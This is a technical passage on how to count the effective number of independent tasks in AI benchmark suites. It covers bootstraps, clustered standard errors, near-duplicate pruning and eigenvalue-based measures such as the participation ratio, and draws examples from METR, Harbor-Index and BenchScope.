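Kwa and colleagues at METR measured the uncertainty with a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the existing data as a stand-in for the population. For each simulated suite, they drew families at random with replacement, so some could appear more than once and others not at all. They then drew tasks from each chosen family and attempts from each chosen task, recalculated the weights and fitted the curve again. They repeated this 10,000 times and used the spread of the results as the margin of error.

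The bootstrap doesn't need a value for ρ. If tasks in a family tend to succeed or fail together, leaving out a family or including it twice changes the result more, which widens the interval. Resampling individual tasks would ignore that correlation and make the interval too narrow.

The method has two opposite errors. Differences between tasks already affect the family averages, so resampling tasks as well as families counts some of that variation twice. But with few families, a bootstrap tends to understate how much families vary. For the average score of 8 families of 5 tasks, with one attempt per task, the bootstrap variance would be about 1.7 times the true variance when ρ is 0 and an eighth too small when ρ is 1. The two errors nearly cancel when ρ is 0.5. A bootstrap doesn't help with the 40 failures, because every resample would also contain only failures.

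The intervals are wide even with about 80 families. METR increased the suite from 170 tasks to 228 in its January 2026 update, and the number of tasks that take people at least 8 hours rose from 14 to 31. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. Only 5 of the 31 long tasks have measured human times. The other times are estimates, and the bootstrap doesn't cover the error in them.

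Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise because the models attempt the same tasks. A suite that happens to contain unusually easy families raises every model's time horizon, so Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the growth trend than in any one model's time horizon. A family's difficulty also partly cancels out when an evaluator subtracts one model's average score from another's. The effective number of independent tasks can therefore be larger for a difference than for either score alone.

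#### Leaving out a whole family

METR also accounts for families when comparing curves that relate success to task length. For each model and family, it removes the model's attempts on that family, fits each curve to the model's remaining results, and predicts the model's success on each removed task. It then combines the errors with the same square-root weighting.

Leaving out one task at a time would make the test too easy, because a curve could predict the result on a 5×5 crossword partly from the 3×3 crossword still in the data. Removing the whole family tests how well the curve predicts results on kinds of task that aren't in the data, which is closer to what people claim when they report a time horizon.

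The curve with the lowest error used one value of β for all models, whereas METR's standard method estimates β separately for each model. The test compares the accuracy of the curves but does not estimate ρ or the effective number of tasks.

### How few tasks can move a result

Claude Opus 4.6 had the longest time horizon of any model when METR published the March analysis. METR estimated it at 11 hours 59 minutes using the whole suite of 228 tasks, but at 7 hours 11 minutes after removing the 34 tasks (about 15%) with public descriptions and solutions. For most other models, removing these tasks changed the 50% time horizon by no more than 5–10%.

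Most of the drop came from RE-Bench, a set of machine learning engineering tasks that take people about 8 hours. The suite includes five of these tasks, and Claude Opus 4.5 had failed some or all of its attempts on four of them.

| RE-Bench task | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Training a small chatbot | 0% | 100% |
| Solving Rust programming problems | 25% | 100% |
| Predicting the best model size | 25% | 86% |
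| Repairing a damaged model | 50% | 100% |

A model may have seen the solutions to public tasks in training. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of them, and METR's simple checks found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised the RE-Bench tasks. METR points out that these tasks all involve optimisation, which Opus 4.6 does particularly well.

Weights and bootstraps account for overlap only within declared families, and the task names suggest that each RE-Bench task is its own family, with full weight. If METR treated the five tasks as one family, each would have a weight of 0.45, and the bootstrap would include or leave out all five together. This might give a shorter time horizon and a wider interval for Opus 4.6.

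Easy tasks can also have a large effect on the estimated time horizon. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every attempt on tasks shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its results had only improved. The occasional failures on short tasks had made the fitted curve slope more gently, which moved the 50% point towards longer tasks.

*How to game the METR plot*, a forum post from late 2025, argues that people infer too much from a few tasks. The original suite had only 14 tasks that take people between 1 and 4 hours, the range in which the leading models' time horizons fell for most of that year. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed about 60% of attempts on tasks of 1 to 2 hours and none on tasks of 2 to 4 hours. According to the post, only 6 tasks were in the 2-to-4-hour range, and most were security puzzles. One shared weakness could therefore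 explain most of those failures. In a reply, one of the METR paper's authors agreed that the limited number and range of tasks was a leading reason people misinterpret time horizons.

The problem gets worse at high success rates. One of the paper's main authors, writing for METR, estimates that measuring a 99% time horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths. The rule of three gives the same figure, since 300 independent passes with no failures are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 1%. If the tasks came in families of 5 with a ρ of 0.5, it would take 900 of them to measure an average score as precisely as 300 independent tasks would.

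### Estimating ρ from results

The variance of a result has two parts, called variance components: how much success rates differ between families, and how much results vary within a family. ρ is the between-family component divided by the total variance.

Suppose a stronger model passes 20 of the 40 capture-the-flag tasks, with 5, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 and 0 passes in the 8 families. A standard estimate of ρ uses two quantities:

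- B, the variation between families, is m times the sum of squared differences between each family's pass rate and the overall rate, divided by F − 1. Here it is 5 × 1.2 / 7 = 0.857.
- W, the variation within families, is the sum of squared differences between each result and its family's pass rate, divided by F(m − 1). Here it is 4 / 32 = 0.125.

The estimate of ρ is (B − W) / (B + (m − 1)W), or 0.54, so the suite's effective number of independent tasks is 12.7 for this model. A conventional 95% interval for ρ runs from about 0.23 to 0.85, so the effective number could be between 9 and 21. This interval is rough because the method assumes normally distributed data, and these results are passes and fails.

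The uncertainty is large because there are only 8 families. The standard error of the estimate is approximately

(1 − ρ)(1 + (m − 1)ρ) × √(2 / (m(m − 1)(F − 1))).

If ρ is 0.5, the standard error of its estimate is 0.18 with 8 families of 5 variants and 0.05 with 80 families of 5. With 8 families and unlimited variants, it would still be 0.13. Adding variants therefore does little to improve the estimate of either ρ or the success rate.

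#### Clustered standard errors

An evaluator can also find the effective number without estimating ρ separately. Miller recommends the clustered standard error, which starts with the ordinary variance of the average score and adds a term for every pair of results in the same family. Each term is the product of the two results' differences from the overall average, divided by n². Pairs that succeed or fail together make the standard error larger.

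In the example, the ordinary standard error is 8.0 percentage points and the clustered one is 13.8. The design effect is the square of the ratio of the clustered error to the ordinary one, 2.95, so the effective number of independent tasks is 13.6, close to the 12.7 from the variance components.

Miller calculated both standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H ask several questions about each passage, and MGSM translates each maths problem into several languages.

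| Benchmark | Clustered ÷ ordinary standard error | Design effect | Effective share of the questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 3.05 | 9.3 | 11% |
| MGSM | 1.88 | 3.5 | 28% |
| RACE-H | 1.10 | 1.2 | 83% |

In both DROP and RACE-H, several questions share a passage, but each DROP question provides much less independent evidence, partly because DROP has many more questions per passage. MGSM has ten versions of each problem, so its design effect implies a ρ of about 0.28. The models' results were far from identical across translations of the same problem, even though translations might seem to be near-duplicates.

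#### Multilevel models

A multilevel model uses many AI models' results to estimate the variance components, including how much families vary in difficulty and how much questions vary within them. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) treats a score as the sum of an overall average, the AI model's ability, the family's difficulty, the question's difficulty and random noise. The method can handle families of different sizes, but it assumes that all pairs of questions in a family are equally alike, which is doubtful for difficulty ladders. If its results differ from Miller's clustered standard error, correlations probably vary from family to family.

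This method can also miss correlation altogether. When families have only a weak effect on pass/fail results, the estimated variance in difficulty between families can be zero. This happened in an early version of Mandujano Reyes's simulations, although he had designed the simulated questions to be correlated. An evaluator who put that zero into the formula would count every task as independent.

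He therefore used clustered standard errors for the final simulations, which had 250 groups of questions. In three settings with increasingly strong grouping, the clustered standard error was on average 1.4, 1.6 and 2.1 times the ordinary one. The groups accounted for 30%, 50% and 60% of the variation in the underlying difficulty scale, but the standard errors imply values of ρ for the pass/fail results of only about 0.08, 0.14 and 0.21. Anyone who uses a variance share from a model like this to count tasks has to convert it to the pass/fail scale first.

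#### Small suites

Bowyer and colleagues tested how well several methods work on small suites that contain related questions. They simulated suites of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, using 100 success rates and running 200 simulations for each combination of rate and size. Questions in a group had the same chance of success, which varied from group to group around the overall rate. The simulations covered a wide range of correlations, with an average ρ of about 0.6.

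They then checked how often each method's interval contained the true success rate. On small tests, intervals from both the ordinary and the clustered standard error contained it less often than they should. Only a Bayesian model that included the groups worked at every test size. It tries many combinations of success rate and correlation and gives more weight to those that best predict the number of passes in each group. Its interval therefore reflects uncertainty about ρ instead of relying on a single estimate.

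The comparison favours the Bayesian model because the model assumed the same distributions of success rates and correlations that generated the data. When Bowyer and colleagues tested it with the wrong distribution of success rates, its intervals still generally did no worse than those from standard errors. The simulations tested intervals for success rates, so they give only indirect evidence of how hard it is to estimate ρ from a few families.

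For a model that fails all 40 tasks, B and W are both zero, so ρ is undefined (0/0), and the Bayesian model's estimate would depend mostly on its prior. An estimate of ρ from another model that passes some of the tasks is more trustworthy when both models fail for similar reasons, for example because neither can do the same decisive step.

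## Counting what remains after near-duplicates are removed

The formulas in the previous section need a list of task families or an estimate of ρ, and many suites have neither. A simpler method is to remove tasks until no two remaining tasks are too similar, then count those that remain. An evaluator has to choose a measure of similarity and a threshold above which two tasks count as duplicates. If pairs of tasks from the same capture-the-flag family are above the threshold and pairs from different families are below it, one task per family remains and the count is 8.

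Evaluators can compare the text or code of the tasks, which requires no test results, or they can compare which models pass them.

### Similar text

The simplest comparison is string overlap, the share of words or characters that two tasks have in common. It finds exact copies and most variants of a template, because only the names and numbers change. Embeddings can also match tasks that have the same content in different words. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model produces from a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

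*Improving Model Evaluation using SMART Filtering of Benchmark Datasets* (Gupta, Ross and colleagues, 2024) presents SMART filtering, a procedure for shrinking multiple-choice benchmarks. One part of the procedure measures the distance between the embeddings of each pair of questions, clusters questions that are closer together than a threshold, and deletes a random half of each cluster. The threshold is the first peak in the distribution of distances.

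Two other filters use models' answers. One deletes most of the questions that seven leading open models all answer correctly with high confidence. The other deletes questions that all seven answer correctly when they see only the answer options, which suggests that the questions were in their training data.

| Benchmark | Questions | Met the "easy" filter | Met the "similar" filter | Total removed | Questions left |
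|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 3,530 | 64.4% | 12.6% | 68.9% | 1,097 |
| MMLU | 14,042 | 35.0% | 3.3% | 43.0% | 8,000 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1,221 | 27.6% | 8.9% | 34.3% | 802 |

The rankings of 29 models hardly changed. Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, was between 0.95 and 0.98 on the three benchmarks. On ARC, where τ was lowest, about 10 of the 406 pairs of models swapped order.

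The last column does not count independent questions, because most of the deleted questions were removed for being easy. The similarity filter alone would have left about 3,090 of ARC's questions. Deleting half of each cluster also leaves many near-duplicates. On the capture-the-flag suite, this method would leave two or three tasks per family, or 16 to 24 in total, even if it identified every family correctly.

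Stable model rankings after questions are deleted don't show that those questions were duplicates. Gupta and colleagues compared SMART filtering with deleting the same number of questions at random, and measured how well the resulting scores correlated with Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by human votes. On MMLU the correlation was 0.767 after random deletion and 0.776 after SMART filtering, and on CommonsenseQA the two were almost identical. The choice of questions made much difference only on ARC, where the correlation was 0.774 after random deletion and 0.845 after SMART filtering.

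Filtering lowered the best model's accuracy on ARC from 93.9% to 83.0%, so the filtered benchmark can't be used to estimate success on the original mix of questions.

Gupta and colleagues checked 100 questions that the similarity filter had deleted and judged 93 to be similar to others, 5 borderline and 2 not similar. The check doesn't show how many similar questions the filter missed. Text comparison would probably miss the obfuscated puzzles in the Evolve-CTF experiment, whose code looks nothing like the original but has the same weakness. It can also delete distinct tasks, because two tasks with similar descriptions may need different solutions.

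### Similar results

In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) compare tasks by their results. They ran 16 systems (8 models, each with two scaffolds) on 6,627 tasks from 54 benchmarks, with three attempts per task. Each task therefore has 16 scores, one per system. They discarded 731 tasks on which all 16 systems scored the same, because correlations can't be computed for tasks whose scores don't vary.

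Their selection procedure is greedy, meaning that it makes the best available choice at each step and never revises it. Applied to the tasks in one benchmark, it works as follows:

1. Calculate the rank correlation between every pair of tasks, which measures how similarly they order the 16 systems. Ignore whether it is positive or negative.
2. Start with the task that has the lowest average correlation with the others.
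3. For each remaining task, find its highest correlation with any task already selected. Add the task for which this number is lowest.
4. Stop when every remaining task has a correlation of at least 0.7 with a selected task, and count the selected tasks.

Shi and colleagues analysed overlap between tasks in the 52 benchmarks that had at least 10 tasks. The selection procedure selected 70% of the tasks in CyberGym and 69% of those in BIX-Bench, a set of questions about analysing biological data. In HumanEvalFix, which asks models to repair short Python functions, the procedure reached the 0.7 limit within the first few selections.

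The high percentages for CyberGym and BIX-Bench come from small samples, in which 7 of 10 and 27 of 39 tasks were selected. The selected share tends to fall as a benchmark grows, because each task has more chances to match one already selected. Five selected tasks would be 50% of a 10-task benchmark but 3% of HumanEvalFix, which had 153 tasks in the analysis.

An evaluator can also group similar tasks and count the groups. Sha and Zhao did this for the 20 categories of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. They defined the distance between two categories as 1 minus the size of their correlation. Their method, average-linkage clustering, starts with each category in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups with the smallest average distance between their members.

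The analysis produced seven groups. The largest contains 6 categories of tasks that require choosing or combining several functions. The next three cover conversations over several turns (5 categories), simple function calls (3) and web search (2), and the other three groups have one category each. These sizes add up to 19, so one category is missing from the published list. The analysis counts groups of categories, so it doesn't give the number of independent tasks in the leaderboard.

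### The choice of threshold

Shi and colleagues also applied their procedure to the 54 benchmarks, treating each as a single unit, and their published sequence shows how the count changes with the threshold.

| Highest correlation allowed | Benchmarks selected (of 54) |
|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 4 |
| Below 0.5 | 6 |
| Below 0.6 | 8 |
| Below 0.65 | 9 |
| Below 0.7 | 12 |

The data provide no reason to set the correlation limit at exactly 0.7. The thirteenth benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, had a correlation of 0.70 with one already selected, so a slightly higher limit would have included it.

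Sha and Zhao suggest flagging two benchmarks as possible duplicates when their correlation exceeds 0.9, and recommend adding a new benchmark to a suite only if its correlation with every existing one is below 0.7. Among the function-calling categories, a 0.9 limit would merge the two web search categories, whose correlation is 0.91. It would keep all three simple-call categories, because their correlations are at most 0.84.

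A small change in correlation can also change the count sharply if it crosses the threshold. Suppose any two tasks in the same capture-the-flag family have a correlation of 0.69, and tasks from different families are unrelated. With a threshold of 0.7, the count is 40. If the correlation were 0.71, the count would be 8. The formula from the previous section gives 10.6 independent tasks at ρ = 0.69 and 10.4 at ρ = 0.71. The comparison is loose, because ρ describes one model's results across many families, while pruning uses many systems' results on two tasks.

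The count also depends on the order of removal. Among three crosswords of increasing difficulty, the middle one may be similar to both of the others while the easiest and hardest are not similar to each other. Keeping the middle one means removing the other two, which leaves a count of 1, whereas removing only the middle one leaves a count of 2.

### Evidence lost with the removed tasks

Pruning gives removed tasks no weight. Two tasks with a ρ of 0.7 count as 1.18 independent tasks, so removing one discards little evidence. The loss grows with family size. At a ρ of 0.5, the capture-the-flag suite counts as 13.3 independent tasks, but keeping one task per family leaves 8.

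An evaluator who checks only whether the ranking of models stays the same can easily miss the loss. Shi and colleagues picked the three tasks in each benchmark that correlated best with the overall score. Rankings from these three tasks had an average correlation of 0.92 with rankings from all the tasks. This figure is somewhat inflated because they chose the tasks using the same 16 systems whose rankings they then tried to reproduce. Even if the rankings matched perfectly, three tasks would be too few to estimate an absolute success rate precisely. If a model fails three independent tasks, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is still 63%.

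Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Redundancy Principles for MLLMs Benchmarks*, tested how well random subsets of questions reproduce results on 18 benchmarks for models that process both images and text. They drew 100 random subsets of each size and compared the models' scores on them with their scores on the full benchmark. About half of the questions were enough to keep the correlation between the subset and full-benchmark rankings above 0.95. Predicting the models' actual scores to a similar standard took more than 90% of the questions.

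Zhang and colleagues call the unneeded half redundant, but a large benchmark of 1,000 unrelated questions would show the same pattern. If models were scored on 500 of them, the standard error of a score would be at most about 2 percentage points, so models 10 points apart would usually stay in the same order.

The result also depended on which models were in the panel. Ranking the 50 weakest models stably took far fewer questions than ranking the 50 strongest. In MMBench, which divides its questions by skill, scores on most pairs of skills had correlations above 0.6 among the weakest models and generally lower correlations among the strongest. The same threshold may therefore yield many duplicates with one panel and few with another.

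### Matches by chance

Two tasks that need unrelated skills can have similar results by chance, especially when there are only 16 systems. Suppose 8 of the 16 systems solve each of two puzzles, and every set of 8 systems is equally likely. If k systems solve both puzzles, the correlation between the two sets of results is k/4 − 1, which is 0.75 when k is 7 and 1 when k is 8.

There are 12,870 ways to choose which 8 systems solve the second puzzle. In 64 of them, 7 of the 8 also solved the first puzzle, and in 1 of them all 8 did. The probability of a correlation of 0.7 or more is therefore 65/12,870, or 0.5%.

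The procedure ignores the sign of the correlation, so it also matches puzzles that nearly opposite sets of systems solved. This doubles the probability to 1.0%. Sha and Zhao advise keeping benchmarks with strongly negative correlations because they provide complementary information, but their own clustering also ignored the sign.

If 8 systems solved each task, each pair of unrelated tasks would have a 1% chance of matching. Forty tasks form 780 pairs, so an evaluator would expect about 8 chance matches even if all the tasks were unrelated. Averaging three attempts gives finer scores than a single pass or fail, which makes chance matches less common. With no tied scores, the chance of a match would be about 0.3% per pair.

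Other features of the panel push the probability up:

- **Repeated models.** Each model appears twice, with different scaffolds. If the scaffold never changed the result, there would be only 8 distinct columns of results. Two puzzles that 4 of the 8 models solved would match 2.9% of the time.
- **Differences in ability.** Suppose 8 systems are strong and 8 are weak, and each puzzle is solved by a random 7 of the strong systems and 1 of the weak ones. Two unrelated puzzles would then match 23% of the time.
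- **Very hard tasks.** If only one system solves each of two tasks, it is the same system one time in 16, and the correlation is then 1. There are only 16 possible patterns of this kind, so any number of unrelated tasks that one system each can solve would count as at most 16.

A correlation limit also commonly fails to remove duplicates, because even exact copies of a task can get different results. If the systems' chances of solving a task are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as in Miller's example, averaging three attempts raises the expected correlation between two copies from 1/3 to only about 0.6. A limit of 0.7 would often keep both copies.

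This kind of noise may have influenced the selection of whole benchmarks. The procedure selects for low correlations, and a benchmark with few tasks has noisy scores, which lower its correlations with all the others. The first benchmark selected, CodePDE, has 5 tasks. SLDBench, with 8, and CyberGym, with 10, were also among the 12 selected. These three may measure unusual skills, but the correlations alone can't distinguish that from noise.

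Near-duplicates that differ in difficulty can also be missed, because the difference limits how strongly two tasks can correlate. A task that 8 of the 16 systems solve on a single attempt can reach a correlation of 0.7 only with tasks that 6 to 10 systems solve. A puzzle and a much harder version of it would therefore both stay in the count.

Comparing results is least useful for finding near-duplicates among tasks that every system fails, which are the tasks that matter most to a claim that models lack a capability. If every system in the panel fails all 40 capture-the-flag tasks, an evaluator can identify near-duplicates only by comparing the tasks' text, code or solutions.

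## Counting by the eigenvalues of the outcome matrix

Pruning requires deciding whether each pair of tasks is a match. An evaluator can avoid that decision by using the actual strength of every correlation between tasks, usually through the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix. These eigenvalues show how many separate ways the models' results differ.

### Eigenvalues as separate ways of differing

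The evaluator builds the correlation matrix by correlating the results of every pair of tasks in the outcome matrix across the models in the panel. Forty tasks give a 40-by-40 matrix, with 1s on the diagonal because every task correlates perfectly with itself. Correlation ignores scale, so each task in effect has a variance of 1.

With two tasks, models can differ in how well they do overall and in how much better they do on one task than the other. If the correlation between the tasks is r, the sum of the two results has variance 1 + r and the difference has variance 1 − r, after dividing both by √2 to keep the scale. These two variances are the eigenvalues. When r is 1, they are 2 and 0, so the models differ in only one way. When r is 0, they are 1 and 1, so the models differ in two unrelated ways.

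For more tasks, the calculation first finds the weighted combination of tasks on which the models differ most. The variance of that combination is the largest eigenvalue. The calculation then finds the combination that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and continues until there are as many combinations as tasks. The eigenvalues of n tasks add up to n because each task contributes a variance of 1.

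In the capture-the-flag suite, let ρ be the correlation between two tasks from the same family, and suppose tasks from different families are uncorrelated. Each family of five tasks then has one eigenvalue of 1 + 4ρ, for the sum of its results, and four of 1 − ρ, for the differences between them. If ρ is 0.5, the suite has 8 eigenvalues of 3 and 32 of 0.5.

### The participation ratio

The participation ratio turns the eigenvalues, written λ, into one number:

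participation ratio = (Σλ)² / Σλ².

If K of the eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the participation ratio is K. It was first used in physics and then became popular in neuroscience as a measure of how many dimensions the activity of a group of neurons has. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) applies it to 15 survey answers, and describes a value near 15 as variation spread evenly and a value near 1 as answers that all move together. Counting the eigenvalues above zero would be much less stable. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) points out that one tiny extra eigenvalue raises that count by a whole unit but barely changes the participation ratio.

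For the capture-the-flag suite at a ρ of 0.5, the eigenvalues add up to 40 and their squares add up to 8 × 9 + 32 × 0.25 = 80. The participation ratio is 40²/80 = 20.

There is a general formula for equal families. The squares of the eigenvalues add up to the same total as the squares of all the entries in the correlation matrix. Each task's row contains a 1 for the task itself, m − 1 entries of ρ for the rest of its family, and zeros everywhere else. The total is therefore n(1 + (m − 1)ρ²), and since the eigenvalues add up to n,

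participation ratio = n² / (n(1 + (m − 1)ρ²)) = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ²).

The result also follows from a formula for clusters of neurons that Mazzucato, Fontanini and La Camera (2016) derived in *Stimuli Reduce the Dimensionality of Cortical Activity*. They showed that the ratio for Q clusters cannot exceed Q/ρ², however many neurons a researcher records. For 8 task families and a ρ of 0.5, the limit is 32.

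The family formula, n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ), is the same as the participation ratio except that it doesn't square ρ. The difference matters most when correlations are weak. At a ρ of 0.1, the participation ratio is 38.5, which suggests almost no overlap, but the family formula gives 28.6. The variance of an average score depends on the sum of the correlations, and many weak correlations can have a large sum. But their squares are tiny, so they hardly change the participation ratio.

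Squaring also discards the sign of the correlation. Suppose two tasks have a correlation of −0.5, so models that pass one tend to fail the other. The errors partly cancel, and the average is as precise as the average of four independent results. But the participation ratio is 1.6, the same as for a correlation of +0.5.

#### Correlations or covariances

A researcher can also calculate the ratio from covariances, which keep each task's variance. A task that half the models pass has a variance of 0.25, while one that 2% pass has a variance of 0.02. With 20 tasks of each kind, all uncorrelated, the ratio would be 40 from correlations and about 23 from covariances.

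Covariances give very hard and very easy tasks little influence, so the count mostly reflects tasks of medium difficulty. Correlations give every task equal influence, including one that a single model solved by luck. Tasks that every model fails add nothing to the covariance version, and their correlations are undefined. *Answering the persona, not the person* uses correlations because it compares people with AI models, and the two groups' answers varied by different amounts overall.

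### The formulas used in genetics

Geneticists developed several other counts from the same eigenvalues. A study may test hundreds of genetic markers (positions where people's DNA commonly differs) for a link with a disease. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the study will almost certainly produce some. Researchers usually correct for this by dividing the 5% threshold by the number of tests. But neighbouring markers are often inherited together, so their tests are correlated, and dividing by the full number makes real links too hard to detect. Researchers therefore divide by an effective number of tests.

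*Association of the IL-10 Gene Family Locus on Chromosome 1*, a study of childhood arthritis, tested 53 markers and used a formula by Nyholt to count them as 30.9 independent tests. This gave a significance threshold of 0.00166, compared with about 0.001 for 53 independent tests.

Cinar and Viechtbauer (2022), in *A Comparison of Methods for Gene-Based Testing That Account for Linkage Disequilibrium*, set out four such formulas side by side. With k tests:

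- Nyholt's count, which builds on earlier work by Cheverud, is 1 + (k − 1)(1 − Var(λ)/k), where Var(λ) is the variance of the eigenvalues.
- Li and Ji's count adds up a contribution from each eigenvalue: 1 if the eigenvalue is at least 1, plus whatever follows the decimal point. An eigenvalue of 2.7 contributes 1.7.
- Galwey's count, which Galwey (2009) introduced in *A new measure of the effective number of tests*, is (Σ√λ)² / Σλ.
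- Gao's count is the number of eigenvalues, starting with the largest, needed to exceed a chosen share of the total, usually 99.5%.

Cinar and Viechtbauer note that the formulas agree at the extremes. They give 1 when all the tests are identical and, with a small exception for Gao's, k when all are unrelated. In between, they can differ greatly. This table shows the results of applying the formulas to the 40 capture-the-flag tasks, treating each task as a test.

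| Formula | Quantity it was built to measure | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family formula | Precision of an average score | 13.3 | 8.7 | 8 |
| Participation ratio | Spread of variation across dimensions | 20 | 9.4 | 8 |
| Li and Ji | Threshold for many correlated tests | 24 | 16 | 8 |
| Galwey | Threshold for many correlated tests | 33.3 | 18.6 | 8 |
| Nyholt | Threshold for many correlated tests | 39 | 36.8 | 36 |

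Gao's count is 40 at a ρ of 0.5, because even the small eigenvalues are needed to reach 99.5%.

Nyholt's formula fails badly when a suite has many separate families. When ρ is 1, the suite consists of 8 puzzles, each copied five times, yet the formula gives a count of 36. The variance of the eigenvalues is 4, far below the 40 it would reach if all the tasks were identical, so the count is close to what the formula would give for independent tasks. Li and Ji proposed their formula because they found that the Cheverud count was too high and made thresholds too strict.

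Their formula also behaves oddly, with the count falling in steps from 40 to 32, 24, 16 and finally 8 as ρ rises from 0 to 1 in this suite. The count is 32 at a ρ of 0.49 and 24 at 0.50, because the eight large eigenvalues rise from 2.96 to 3 and their fractional parts drop from 0.96 to 0. In a real suite, the eigenvalues would differ from one another and the steps would blur together.

The genetics counts are mostly higher than the other two because false alarms are rare. Two tests with a correlation of 0.5 seldom both cross a threshold of about one in a thousand, so each test adds almost its full chance of a false alarm. If the 40 results were normally distributed test statistics with a ρ of 0.5, calculating the false-alarm rate directly would give an effective number of about 37. Li and Ji's 24 is too low in this artificial case, although *Estimating Genome-Wide Significance for Whole-Genome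 Sequencing Studies* found that their count agreed well with simulations on real genetic data.

None of this helps an evaluator estimate a model's success rate. A geneticist wants to know how many chances there were for a rare error, whereas an evaluator wants to know how far an average over 40 tasks might be from the average over all similar tasks. Using 39 instead of 13.3 as the effective number of tasks would make the margin of error about 40% too narrow.

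### The participation ratio of 22 benchmarks

In *BenchScope*, published in March 2026, Sha and Zhao apply the participation ratio to AI benchmarks and call the result "effective dimensionality". They subtract each task's average pass rate from its row of the outcome matrix to remove differences in difficulty between tasks. They then calculate the participation ratio from the covariances between tasks. The result cannot exceed the number of rows or columns, whichever is smaller.

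They did this for 22 benchmarks and more than 8,400 model evaluations. The last column of this selection gives the ratio expected from random results, explained below.

| Benchmark | Rows × models | Participation ratio | Random results |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench (Python programming) | 1,140 × 153 | 28.9 | 134.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 500 × 134 | 7.9 | 105.7 |
| MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge) | 12,257 × 47 | 6.8 | 46.8 |
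| LiveCodeBench (competition programming) | 1,055 × 52 | 6.2 | 49.6 |
| Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard | 1,000 × 109 | 1.5 | 98.3 |
| GAIA (general assistant tasks) | 3 × 3,098 | 1.2 | 3.0 |

GAIA's figure is low partly because its matrix has one row for each of three difficulty levels instead of one for each task, so the figure could not have exceeded 3. Seven of the 22 benchmarks have this kind of problem. The figures for the others still range from 1.5 to 33.0, with the highest for a second version of BigCodeBench.

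*BenchScope* gives the largest component's share of the variation in SWE-bench Verified as 34.4% in the main results but 50.5% in a later passage. If one component accounts for a share f of the variation, the participation ratio cannot exceed 1/f². That limit is 8.5 for 34.4% and 3.9 for 50.5%, so only the smaller share is consistent with a ratio of 7.9.

#### The random baseline

A matrix of random passes and fails would not have a participation ratio equal to its number of tasks. With a limited panel, even unrelated tasks show some correlation by chance. The average squared correlation between two unrelated tasks across N models is about 1/N. In a matrix of T tasks, the squares therefore add up to about T + T²/N, and

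random baseline = T² / (T + T²/N) = TN / (T + N).

Sha and Zhao derive this formula from random matrix theory and report that it agrees with simulations to within 10% for all 22 benchmarks. For SWE-bench Verified, the formula gives 105.7, about 13 times the measured 7.9, so the agents' results are far more alike than they would be by chance.

The baseline also shows that a small panel of systems makes the participation ratio too low. With 16 systems, the number in the Harbor-Index study, 40 unrelated tasks would have a ratio of about 11. If the 40 tasks instead formed 8 families with a ρ of 0.5, the ratio would be about 9 with 16 systems, 17 with 134 and 20 with an unlimited panel.

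Sha and Zhao suggest building a suite by repeatedly adding the task that raises the participation ratio most. When they chose 50 BigCodeBench tasks this way, the ratio reached 37.8, close to the random baseline of 37.7 for 50 tasks and 153 models. The selected tasks were about as unrelated as coin flips, which might mean that they test very different skills or that luck decided many of the results. The results were not all luck, because rankings of the models based on the 50 tasks still agreed fairly well with the full ranking (a Kendall's τ of 0.85).

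#### How many of BigCodeBench's dimensions stand out

Sha and Zhao used a permutation test to find out how many of BigCodeBench's 28.9 dimensions were more than noise. They shuffled the results 100 times to break the links between tasks and recalculated the components each time. Eight of the real components were significant, meaning each was larger than its shuffled counterpart in at least 95% of the shuffles. The largest was 12 times the size that shuffling produced, and the eighth was only 1.03 times that size.

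They also split the 153 models into random halves 50 times and checked whether both halves produced the same components. The largest component was similar in both halves, with an average correlation of 0.86. The next had a correlation of 0.69, and all the others were below 0.5. Sha and Zhao conclude that BigCodeBench has 8 or 9 statistically significant dimensions, of which 2 or 3 are reproducible, and that the participation ratio overstates the true number by a factor of three or four.

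That conclusion may go too far. A permutation test counts the components that stand out from noise in a given panel of models. Chance correlations shrink as the panel grows, so a larger panel could reveal components that 153 models are too few to detect. There is good evidence for eight dimensions, but there may be more.

### Corrections for small panels and luck

Chun and colleagues studied the effect of matrix size for recordings of neurons, where researchers observe only some of the brain's cells and show only some of the possible images. For large matrices, they found approximately

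1/measured ratio = 1/rows + 1/columns + 1/true ratio,

where the true ratio is the value for unlimited rows and columns. The random baseline is the special case in which the true ratio is unlimited.

This formula closely matches the estimates in *BenchScope*. Sha and Zhao fitted curves to how each benchmark's ratio grows with the number of models, and estimated that it would level off at 8.4 for SWE-bench Verified and 35.4 for BigCodeBench. Correcting their measured values for the number of models alone, with the term 1/columns, gives 8.4 and 35.6. The ratio also depends on the type of model in the panel, which the formula does not correct for.

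Chun and colleagues also worked out a correction that doesn't depend on the matrix being large. The participation ratio can be written as one average of products of matrix entries divided by another. Products that use the same row or column twice inflate both averages, so the corrected estimator leaves them out.

Luck has the opposite effect and raises the participation ratio, because it adds variation to each task that is unrelated to the other tasks. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), which measures the internal states of language models, describes how this kind of noise adds about the same amount to every eigenvalue, making them more equal. The amount of noise varied by a factor of 700 between the models the paper compared, so a difference in their ratios could reflect noise alone.

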